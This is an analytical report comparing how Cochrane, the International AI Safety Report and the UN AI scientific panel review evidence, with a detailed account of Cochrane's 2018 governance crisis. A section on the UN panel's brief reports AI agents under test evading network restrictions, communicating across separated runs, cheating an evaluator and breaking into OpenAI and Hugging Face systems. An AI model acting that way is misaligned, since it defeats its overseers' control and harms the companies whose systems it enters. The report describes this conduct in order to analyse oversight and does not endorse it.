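The Board practically conceded the point about central control when it told members that Cochrane could no longer operate as a federation of largely independent groups, and that anyone who used its name had to follow its rules. The charge that Cochrane was becoming too commercial also has some substance, although Bastian says the business approach began well before Wilson and had helped to fund the Nordic centre. Gøtzsche also blamed his expulsion on campaigns against his work on the drug industry, but his letter gives no evidence that any company influenced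 the vote.

The best evidence for intolerance of dissent concerns members other than Gøtzsche. Some told the Board that they had posted a cartoon about Cochrane's policies on Twitter and the communications department had then asked them not to comment in that way. They asked whether this counted as "bad behaviour". The Board's reply did not mention the cartoon. Cochrane Work, Verbeek's group, warned that talk of "zero tolerance" was making people afraid to speak.

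The vague wording also hurt Gøtzsche. At the annual meeting, the Board spoke of a world in which people were calling out behaviour that causes "pain and misery", which he took as a hint at sexual harassment. In webinars on 4 and 5 October, the co-chairs told members that nobody had alleged sexual or physical misconduct. They could have said so from the start without breaching anyone's privacy.

### What changed afterwards

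The Cochrane Council, which represented the groups, asked members for their views and found them divided. In its *Report to the Governing Board*, it warned that it had heard from only a small proportion of members and could not tell what the majority thought. It advised the Board to review the reasons and procedure for ending someone's membership. Some members wanted the whole Board to stand for re-election. The Board refused and held elections only for vacant seats.

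By 11 December members had elected four new trustees, and Koster and Burton (2018) wrote that the Board and the Council had agreed on three priorities. Bastian lists them as an online forum for members, a code of conduct, and procedures for handling breaches of the code. The Board had also promised a clearer spokesperson policy and legally binding agreements with the institutions that host Cochrane groups. These changes were sensible, but the binding agreements also gave the central office more of the control that Gøtzsche had complained about.

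The crisis delayed a discussion of how to involve members. In November, Verbeek, Antes and colleagues (2018), including two of the trustees who had resigned, wrote to the Board about four policy issues. Cochrane (2018) replied that the Board had meant to discuss member engagement in September, but other events had taken priority, and it would now do so in April 2019.

It is hard to say how much the crisis affected the conflict-of-interest rules. The Board had begun reviewing them before the expulsion, and the 2020 version did not include the total ban that Gøtzsche wanted.

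In 2025 Gøtzsche asked Cochrane to correct, remove or document its claims about him. Cochrane took down its final statement as a gesture of goodwill and "without any admission", but maintained that the expulsion had been appropriate. Gøtzsche wrongly calls this an admission of guilt. He says Cochrane later removed the earlier statement and the video of the annual meeting too. If so, Cochrane has made it harder to check either side's story.

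### Rules for an AI grading body

A reviewer at a body that grades AI safety research will eventually think a colleague's rating is too favorable to a developer. That reviewer should be free to publish the criticism under their own name if they list the studies they think are missing or misread. Editors who had no part in the original review should have to respond by a fixed date and attach the exchange to the review. Under such a rule, readers could have seen both the critique of the HPV review and Cochrane's own findings about it.

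Reviewers will also have opinions on AI policy, and some of the people best able to judge a safety test may have publicly supported or opposed limits on AI development. A simple rule would reserve the body's name for its published reviews and a short list of official tasks, such as asking developers for data, and treat everything else reviewers write or say as personal. An official could then object to an article like the one in Politiken because it used the body's name, without having to judge whether the article was right.

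Misconduct cases should be decided by people more independent of the dispute than Cochrane's Board was. The Board employed the manager whom Gøtzsche had accused, and he had also accused one of its co-chairs. After the resignations, the remaining Board members heard his appeal. An outside panel could decide such cases on written charges, and different people could hear any appeal. If the board had to approve an expulsion, a two-thirds threshold would be reasonable. Under that rule, the motion against Gøtzsche would have needed eight of the 12 votes and would have failed.

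Verbeek thought that early mediation might have limited the damage, while Bastian doubts that anything could have resolved the conflict. She may be right, but Cochrane had little to lose by trying mediation. Even after expelling Gøtzsche, Cochrane said he could continue as an author of its reviews, so it could presumably have chosen a milder penalty, such as removing him as a director but keeping him as an ordinary member.

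A board that depends on volunteers also has to answer to them. Cochrane's members elected Gøtzsche knowing that he opposed the leadership, and 20 months later six trustees were enough to begin his removal. The Board argued that under British charity guidance, trustees serve the charity rather than their voters and must comply with the board's decisions. Under that guidance, a board could still publish its votes and the dissenters' reasons, as many courts do. If Cochrane had allowed this, the four trustees might have stayed to hear the appeal.

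## The International AI Safety Report

Nobody yet reviews AI safety research under Cochrane-style rules. The closest thing governments have is the International AI Safety Report, which regularly surveys research on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how people can reduce the risk. The report synthesises evidence for a whole field, which is one of the three jobs of a Cochrane-style body. It doesn't do the other two, certifying individual studies and grading the combined evidence.

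### How it began

The report came out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries attending agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025). Britain then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

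In February 2024 the UK government published the rules for the work in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Under these rules, the process should be open and publicly known, except where governments have to protect confidential or classified information. The UK government said the principles drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. That model explains a lot about the resulting report, because climate assessments survey a whole field for governments, while a Cochrane review answers one narrow question.

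An interim version appeared in May 2024, in time for the next summit in Seoul. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out on 3 February 2026. It is narrower and concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage.

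Britain also provides most of the report's secretariat, which for the 2026 edition had nine people at the UK's AI Security Institute and five at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The UK agreed with the other participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a suitable long-term international host for the report (UK government, 2025).

### Who writes it and who checks it

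Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers of the report besides Bengio: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and 24 others. Publicity for the report usually mentions more than 100 experts, and some readers take them all to be authors. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for example, says that over 100 independent experts authored the report. At least 13 of the 33 writers had contributed to the first edition. The writers work mainly at universities and non-profit organisations, and none lists a frontier developer as an employer. They include Rishi Bommasani, who had called evidence synthesis for AI "nascent", and Stephen Casper, who had warned that appeals to evidence can delay regulation.

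The rest of the hundred are mostly advisers. Specialists from outside the team read the early drafts. The writers then send a combined draft to three groups:

- an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate
- 24 senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu
- representatives of companies and civil society

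Eighteen companies and about 30 civil society organisations reviewed the 2026 edition. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of the civil society organisations, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ members of the writing team.

The writers and the Chair decide which comments to accept. Bengio oversees the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. At Cochrane, by contrast, editors who did not write a review decide whether to publish it. The AI report's arrangement protects its writers from governments and companies, neither of which can veto a sentence. But nobody outside the team has the authority to tell the writers that they have misread a study.

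Letting companies comment is reasonable because they may know of factual errors about their own models. But the edition does not include their comments, so readers can't see what changes OpenAI or Anthropic requested or whether the writers agreed to them.

### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Governments take part mainly by nominating someone to the advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues list nominees from 29 countries. The European countries are the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Switzerland and Ukraine. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines are the Asian countries, and Israel, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are the Middle Eastern ones. The others are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda in Africa, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile in the Americas, and Australia and New Zealand. The European Union,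 the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also nominated members. The common claim of "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct only because it counts these three organisations.

The United States is missing from the list. Bengio confirmed that it declined to back this edition, though it had backed the first. The two updates his team published in late 2025 still referred to 30 countries, which is consistent with one country having dropped out since.

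The US government now has no nominee on the panel, which probably matters more for the report's political influence than for its content. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and other American universities helped write the report, and the leading American developers reviewed it. But most leading developers are based in the United States, and its government has the most direct power over them.

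"Backing" also implies fairly little here. The panel gives only technical feedback and doesn't endorse any policy. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China's place on the list therefore doesn't show that China accepts the findings.

Not all of the panel's nominees are independent of their governments. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report*, last updated in July 2025, lists Mona Nemer, Canada's Chief Science Advisor. Under the notice, panel members are supposed to share and promote the findings in their own countries. This makes some of them a useful link to ministers, but that role differs from an independent reviewer's. Ireland's nominee for the first edition, Ciarán Seoighe, told Silicon Republic that he had worked as a conduit to the country's AI experts.

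### Updates between editions

Bengio wrote in his foreword to the *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) that AI was moving too fast for "a single yearly publication". Key Updates are shorter reports on the subjects that have changed most since the last full edition.

The October 2025 update covered capabilities and the risks that follow from them. It reported that, within a year, the length of software tasks the best AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long the tasks take people. Policymakers who relied on the January edition would have missed most of that change.

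The *Second Key Update* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) followed in November and dealt with safeguards. The team reported that at least 12 companies now had frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models, more than twice as many as before. They also reported that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. The accompanying chart used developer-reported success rates from a paper that Anthropic had cited.

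These updates probably get less outside scrutiny than a full edition. The October update thanks five people for feedback and the November one thanks three, while the 2026 edition names dozens of individual reviewers as well as companies and civil society groups. A small team can publish quickly partly because it doesn't have to respond to as many reviewers.

### Comparison with a Cochrane review

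The table compares Cochrane's methods with Bengio and colleagues' description of their own in the 2026 edition. "Not stated" means that this description doesn't cover the point. The principles and procedures that the Chair and the panel agreed on are in a separate document.

| Feature | Cochrane review | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Question fixed in advance | Yes, in a protocol that names the patients, treatment, comparison and outcomes | Three broad questions about capabilities, risks and risk management; protocol not stated |
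| Published search | Names the databases and the date of the last search | Covers evidence published before December 2025; databases and search terms not stated |
| Inclusion rules | Set in advance, such as randomised trials of at least 12 months | "A broad range" of scientific, technical and socioeconomic evidence; rules for excluding studies not stated |
| Risk-of-bias check | A standard tool for each important outcome | An asterisk for industry-affiliated sources, and comments on some studies' weaknesses; standard tool not stated |
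| Certainty rating | High, moderate, low or very low | Phrases such as "substantial uncertainty", and lists of evidence gaps; rating scale not stated |
| Conflict rule for authors | At least two-thirds free of relevant financial conflicts, including the first and last authors | Lists the writers' institutions; conflict rule and declarations of interest not stated |
| Treatment of dissent | May publish critical letters with the authors' replies | Writers accept feedback "where appropriate" and describe disagreements among experts; procedure for dissenting contributors not stated |
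| Update cycle | Varies, and may take years | Roughly yearly, with Key Updates in October and November 2025 |

Fixing the outcomes in advance would have prevented at least one apparent contradiction. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The accompanying press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), refers to tasks of "multiple hours". Both statements can be true, because agents can complete longer tasks if a lower success rate is accepted. But a journalist who read the press release and an official who read the summary would get very different ideas of what AI can do. A protocol would have required the team to choose a success rate and use it throughout.

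The lack of search and inclusion rules is a bigger problem, because readers can't tell whether the writers judged a missing study too weak or never found it. Readers of a Cochrane review can rerun the published search and check whether the missing study met the criteria. Critics of Cochrane's HPV vaccine review did something similar when they claimed it had missed nearly half of the eligible trials.

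The lack of a stated conflict rule matters because some of the writers are assessing their own research, even though none works for a frontier developer. The chapter on biological and chemical weapons cites a study which found that 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse. Richard Moulange, one of the report's 33 writers, co-wrote that study. The chapter also cites a paper for the more sceptical view that practical obstacles still stop most novices. Three other writers of the report, Casper, Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, co-wrote that paper with others.

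The writing team at least includes people with different views, and a field this small would struggle to find 33 experts whose own work the report didn't discuss. But Cochrane's rule against reviewers judging their own studies would be easy to adopt. The 2026 edition doesn't show who drafted each chapter, so readers can't tell whether the writers followed such a rule informally.

### Tracing one finding to its sources

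In one of the most widely reported findings of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that several major developers released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 after they "could not rule out" that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. The finding appears in the list of key developments, the executive summary and the introduction, but only the chapter on biological and chemical risks cites sources for it.

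All five citations are to developers' documents about their own models. The chapter also contains a box describing what each company concluded.

| Developer | Documents cited | Conclusion, as the box describes it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | System cards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent | Treated both as "High capability" as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" |
| Anthropic | System cards for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tests of Opus 4 did not show that it had reached the danger threshold, but the company could not rule out that further tests would |
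| Google DeepMind | Model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | The model set off an "early warning" alert for chemical and biological risk |

The companies used three different frameworks and reached somewhat different conclusions. The statements from OpenAI and Anthropic are both about missing proof, whereas an early warning alert seems to be a sign that a model is approaching a limit the company has set. The International AI Safety Report puts all three into one sentence, which makes the companies' evidence look more uniform than it is.

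The sentence also makes two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first, about why companies added safeguards, has reasonable support because a company's own document is the natural source for its reasons. A sceptic might still suspect that a developer benefits from seeming cautious or from suggesting that its product is powerful. The second, about what the models can do, has very little support, because "could not rule out" is compatible with a model that would give a novice a great deal of help and with one that would give none. A minister could easily read the sentence as evidence of danger, when the companies reported only that their tests had not settled the question.

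Elsewhere in the chapter, the International AI Safety Report says that "substantial uncertainty" remains about how much AI adds to the overall risk, and gives the opposing argument that novices still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Another box explains why the evidence is poor. Researchers who test whether AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or arms treaties, so they often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Even then, developers sometimes withhold results they consider too sensitive.

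It is harder for readers to see who produced the evidence. The writers put an asterisk next to a source if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for one. All five citations have the asterisk. This is a good, simple device that other reviewers could copy, but it has limits:

- The asterisk appears only with citations, so people who read only the executive summary never see it.
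- A paper with exactly half of its authors at AI companies doesn't get one.
- The definition covers publishers and authors but not funders, although Cochrane's own research links company funding to favourable results.
- Two documents from the Frontier Model Forum have no asterisk, although the writers themselves call the forum an AI industry consortium. It is presumably exempt because it isn't a for-profit company.

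The chapter also depends heavily on one of the five documents, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which it cites at least eight times. The card is its only source for a "recently published real-world uplift study", in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. (An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI.) The sentence about this study does not name Anthropic, so readers need the asterisk or the reference list to learn that a developer published this test of its own models. The chapter also mentions earlier studies that found little or no effect, and it describes the evidence as mixed, which is fair.

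The chapter cites the companies' published cards, not the data behind them. A systematic reviewer would have listed the five documents, asked the companies for the underlying test protocols and results, and recorded what each refused to provide. Cochrane's reviewers were in a similar position with Tamiflu in 2006. The chapter's writers are more open about the weakness of their evidence than Cochrane was then, but they have no agreed way to show how much that weakness lowers their trust in a finding.

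### What the format does better

A systematic review could not have replaced the 2026 edition. The report covers eight kinds of risk, from cyberattacks to lost jobs. It also covers what AI can do now, what it might do by 2030 and how developers manage the dangers. BISI counts 1,451 references in the report's 220 pages. Eleven authors wrote the Alzheimer's review, which answered one question about 17 trials. At that rate, a team the size of the report's could have produced roughly three such reviews, which would have left out most of these subjects.

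Some of the report's subjects also don't suit a systematic review. Researchers can't yet run trials on the AI of 2030, so Bengio and colleagues use four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. For loss of control, where AI systems escape human direction, they have to rely partly on laboratory studies and theory. Such evidence would probably be rated very low under GRADE, but a government still needs to know that loss of control is possible and why experts disagree about it.

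The report is also more up to date at publication than the Alzheimer's review. Its evidence runs to the end of November 2025, about nine weeks before publication, while the Alzheimer's reviewers did their last search 36 weeks before theirs. The 2026 edition was not especially quick to produce overall, taking about a year from the start of planning in February 2025, compared with at most fifteen and a half months for the Alzheimer's review after registration. The writers seem to gain most of their advantage at the end, because they can add a new study without repeating a search or recalculating an average.

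Because governments are involved, the report has readers that few academic reviews can expect. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and its organisers timed its release to inform the AI summit that India hosted the same month. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which probably helps countries that disagree about regulation support it.

The International AI Safety Report doesn't rate the certainty of its findings, so officials who read "substantial uncertainty" in chapter after chapter can't tell which findings are weakest. One possible defence is that a page of "very low" ratings could push governments towards waiting. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose policies that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The risk of delay is a reason to explain the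 ratings carefully, but not a strong reason to leave them out.

### Criticisms and replies

In his foreword, Bengio calls the report "the most rigorous assessment" available of AI capabilities, risks and risk management. It may well be the most thoroughly reviewed one, but rigour also depends on how the writers chose their evidence, and outsiders can't check that without a published search. With so many expert reviewers, someone would probably notice if an important, well-known study were missing. Reviewers are much less likely to notice the absence of an obscure study with an unwelcome result, which is the kind a systematic search is designed to find.

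Before the first full edition came out, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wanted an assessment of advanced AI with wider international participation, a broader range of sources and a permanent institutional home. The report has partly met the demand for wider participation. Its panel includes nominees from Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines, but almost all of its writers work at institutions in North America or Europe.

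Critics could also object that Bengio, who oversees a report that makes no recommendations, has publicly called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. When the 2026 edition came out, he said in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that slow progress on managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers." He also said that reaching an international agreement was in countries' rational interest, but made clear that he was saying this as a researcher and not as Chair.

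Bengio made that distinction, as Cochrane had asked Peter Gøtzsche to do. Cochrane's conflict rules would also let someone with published opinions lead a review, as long as they declared them. Bengio's views are so well known that a declaration would add little. The better safeguard would be an editor who took no part in the writing and could insist on changes, since the Chair currently has the final say over both the text and the response to its critics.

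The report still has no permanent host. Carnegie considered three candidates in 2024 and found a drawback in each. A network of government AI safety institutes would be the logical successor but faced an uncertain future. The OECD had experience with similar work but was somewhat exclusive. The International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, was less politicised but had weaker funding. Carnegie thought the United Nations could also host the report, but warned that producing it alongside a broader one might make it slower, less focused and less independent.

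Britain was still providing much of the secretariat in 2026, through its AI Security Institute. The writers have full discretion over the content, and there is no sign that Britain has interfered. But the institute also tests models and publishes research that the report cites. Britain could also stop paying for its share of the secretariat, as it ended its core funding for Cochrane's review groups in 2023.

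## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sits within an international organisation, the United Nations, while the International AI Safety Report does not. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, is one of the panel's two co-chairs. The panel's job is to synthesise findings, and its mandate does not require it to certify individual studies or grade the combined evidence.

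### Forty experts and a short mandate

In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, the General Assembly asked the panel for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel can also publish shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may set out the evidence for a decision but not tell governments what to decide. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

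The panel's mandate excludes military AI. According to its preliminary report, this exclusion also covers chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel can therefore examine whether AI helps a lone amateur make a pathogen, but not whether it helps an army make one.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the panel's *FAQ*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. The panel still includes two Americans, along with two people from China and two from Germany, the most the resolution allows from any country. The other 34 members each come from a different country. All members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

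Those terms run until early 2029, but the panel may not last that long. The resolution lets the General Assembly use a review of digital policy planned for 2027 to decide whether to continue the panel. Because the panel will soon need governments' support, it has a reason to avoid offending them, even if they can't edit its reports.

### A report written in a month and a half

The members first met on 3 March 2026. Guterres told them that they would settle their working methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment within a few months, according to the UN's record of his remarks, *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. An "inaugural annual report" was due in July, according to the panel's FAQ. On 1 July the panel published a preliminary report instead, and a launch announcement gave 2027 as the date of the first comprehensive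 report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said at the launch that the members wrote the report in "about a month and a half", according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report's figures go up to May, so its newest evidence was about a month old at publication, which is more recent than the International AI Safety Report's evidence was when it was published.

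This speed probably affected the method. In describing its process, the panel says how many meetings it held, but not how members searched for studies or decided which to leave out. It calls the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that much of the outside criticism was still to come.

In its passage on jobs, the panel cites American research that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that showed almost no effect. It calls the difference evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But it gives no age range for the Danish figure, so the results may differ because the two studies measured different people in different ways. Later in the report, the panel takes the safer view that research doesn't yet allow a clear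 conclusion about AI's effect on the labour market.

The panel also relies on the International AI Safety Report, for example when it says that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The references show this, but few ministers will check them. A minister who reads the same warning in both reports could therefore take the second as independent confirmation of the first. Readers of Cochrane's 2006 Tamiflu review could make the same mistake.

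### What "broad consensus" covers

The panel says its task is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. According to a disclaimer in the preliminary report, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa went further and called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". The two descriptions can't both be literally true, because if members could reject individual points, some of the report goes beyond that minimum.

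Ressa also said that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That may be right, but readers can't tell how much higher the members' concern goes, because the disclaimer doesn't identify which points any members rejected. A finding that 39 members accepted would look the same as one that 21 accepted.

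The panel is more open about gaps in the research. It lists seven subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how much AI helps non-state groups misuse biology. The list is useful to governments, but it doesn't show where the panel's members disagree.

A reporter at the launch asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized". However, the preliminary report calls platforms for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes one based at the United Nations as a promising option. This is close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that houses the panel.

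### The brief on the Hugging Face incident

By late September 2026 the panel had published one more document, the thematic brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It deals with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity between May and July. The agents got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

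The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by the third-party evaluator METR, and wider research. OpenAI was therefore a main source on its own failure, but it had little reason to invent an embarrassing story, and the panel could check its account against those from Hugging Face and METR.

The brief appeared on 21 September, about two months after the incident, as an "advance unedited version". The panel plans to post updates and keep earlier versions available, so readers can see what it changed. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

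The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Yet its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", though it also says that the brief doesn't predict severe loss of control. The dpa-AFX news story, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, put "unraveling" in its first sentence and left out that caveat.

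### Conflicts of interest and funding

Under resolution 79/325, candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. The resolution doesn't specify who examines these declarations, whether the public may see them, or when a member with a conflict must stay out of a decision. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, but that promise doesn't cover incentives such as owning shares in an AI company.

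Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Under Cochrane's rules, none of the four could write a review of their employer's models. The preliminary report contains no declarations of interest, so readers can't tell how many of the other 36 members receive consulting fees or research grants from AI companies.

Conflicts of interest can also come from governments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. A private declaration would do little to settle such a complaint, because other countries couldn't see what the expert had declared.

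The General Assembly gave the panel no separate budget. It asked for staff support "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions, which the panel must make public. The preliminary report lists support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It doesn't give the amounts or any conditions.

### The critics and the panel's response

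Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published their criticism of the panel a week after the preliminary report came out. They say they have no evidence of capture by industry or governments, but they object that the panel expects the public to trust its independence without showing how it protects that independence.

The resolution contains no step at which governments approve the panel's text, and the FAQ already stated that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Tucker and colleagues are therefore too harsh when they write that it is unclear whether governments filter the text. Their question about who sets the agenda is stronger. The panel can choose the subjects of its briefs, but it writes in its preliminary report that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

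The critics' objection that the panel relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them is only partly fair. Two of the three benchmark scores that open the panel's review of the evidence come from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the research on the length of tasks AI systems can complete comes from METR. Neither is a frontier developer. But the panel doesn't mark sources with ties to industry, whereas the International AI Safety Report marks them with asterisks.

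Tucker and colleagues think the panel gives catastrophic risks more attention than the harms of existing systems, and they note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. But the panel discusses children, minority languages and elections at some length, so the imbalance is debatable. McNeil argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) that any decision about what counts as a risk or an opportunity rests on political assumptions. The panel could answer both criticisms by publishing how it chose and ranked its topics.

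Tucker and colleagues want a published method for handling evidence and disagreement, full declarations of interest, and a standing committee that can require members to recuse themselves. They would pool donations, so that no government's money pays for a particular report. They also want records of the panel's deliberations, but members from countries with intolerant governments may speak less freely if officials at home can read those records. A short, anonymous statement of each dissenting view would avoid much of that risk.

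Oweke, writing in June, before the preliminary report appeared, explains why the rules are so thin. He had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Those countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel was run and how its experts were chosen, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not specify how the panel should make its rules. Oweke says the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must now write and administer those rules. That would put them in an awkward position if a member accused one of them of breaking a rule.

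According to Oweke, governments also didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat, but the office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies. Tucker and colleagues see this as a problem because the office has its own policy mandate. The panel says the secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work, and that the people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

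The panel doesn't seem to have replied directly to the Umeå researchers. In its September press release, it repeated that its findings need no UN approval. That addresses interference by the UN, but not the questions about members' interests, donors' conditions or minority views. The panel could still answer those questions before the comprehensive report in 2027.

### What approval by governments would change

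The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role.

| Feature | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The panel's own leaders | A plenary of member governments |
| Who approves the summary | The panel | Governments, line by line |
| Length of a cycle | One year, with briefs in between | Six to seven years |
| How authors express confidence | Ordinary words such as "may" and "likely" | A fixed vocabulary |
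| Declarations of interest | Required, but absent from the preliminary report | Confidential, with review by a standing committee |

Line-by-line approval adds authority because a government can't easily disown a sentence its own delegates accepted. The United States voted against the appointment of the AI panel's members and has accepted none of the panel's findings, so it can dismiss those findings with little political consequence.

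But approval would also have let the United States contest the wording. American delegates might have objected to the finding that their country has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, or to the remark about developers' goodwill. Other governments would have had their own objections, and a text they could all accept would probably be blander. The panel is already cautious without governments editing its text. Its account of AI in elections describes faked recordings of politicians without naming the countries, and identifies Romania only in a footnote about a court ruling.

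The delay caused by government approval is harder to measure. Oweke says climate politics has made IPCC approval increasingly difficult, but drafting and expert review take up far more of the six- or seven-year cycle than the final session with governments. AI would change a great deal over such a cycle. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Even a much shorter approval process would have made it difficult to publish the Hugging Face brief within two months.

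*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from the University of Oxford, offered a compromise by recommending an advisory council of 40 countries alongside a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts. This design would have given governments a formal role, but it would also have brought their disagreements into the panel.

The IPCC's vocabulary is easier to copy. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees. When it can estimate a probability, it uses defined terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The AI panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which could mean a chance of 1% or of 60%. Under the IPCC's rules, the panel would have to choose a more precise term or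 state only its confidence in the finding. The panel could adopt such a scale for its 2027 report without asking any government, and members who couldn't agree on a rating would have to show readers where they differed.

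## Reviews, journals and grading schemes started by AI researchers

Governments created the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel, and neither rates the certainty of its findings on a fixed scale. Researchers have begun to review, referee and grade AI research themselves, mostly in small teams that don't coordinate with each other.

### A review of the whole field

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is one of the broadest systematic reviews of the risks AI safety researchers study and the remedies they propose. It argues against treating the field as mainly concerned with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future.

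They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning together with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", plus a term connected with building, running or retiring a system. They also followed citations from 11 influential papers to catch important preprints. They found 2,666 papers through the indexes and 117 through citations. After dropping papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use, they had 383 left, about one in seven.

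The largest group of papers in the review dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a natural extension of ordinary engineering safety. But "robust" is a standard word in statistics for methods that tolerate bad data, so their search would have found many such papers whatever the field's priorities were. The size of this group is therefore weak evidence of how much of AI safety such work makes up.

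The focus on peer-reviewed work leaves out most preprints, much of what AI companies publish, and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as the authors acknowledge. The volunteers behind the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* searched those sources, so the two reviews probably overlap very little. The search for peer-reviewed work ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and the resulting review came out 15 months later.

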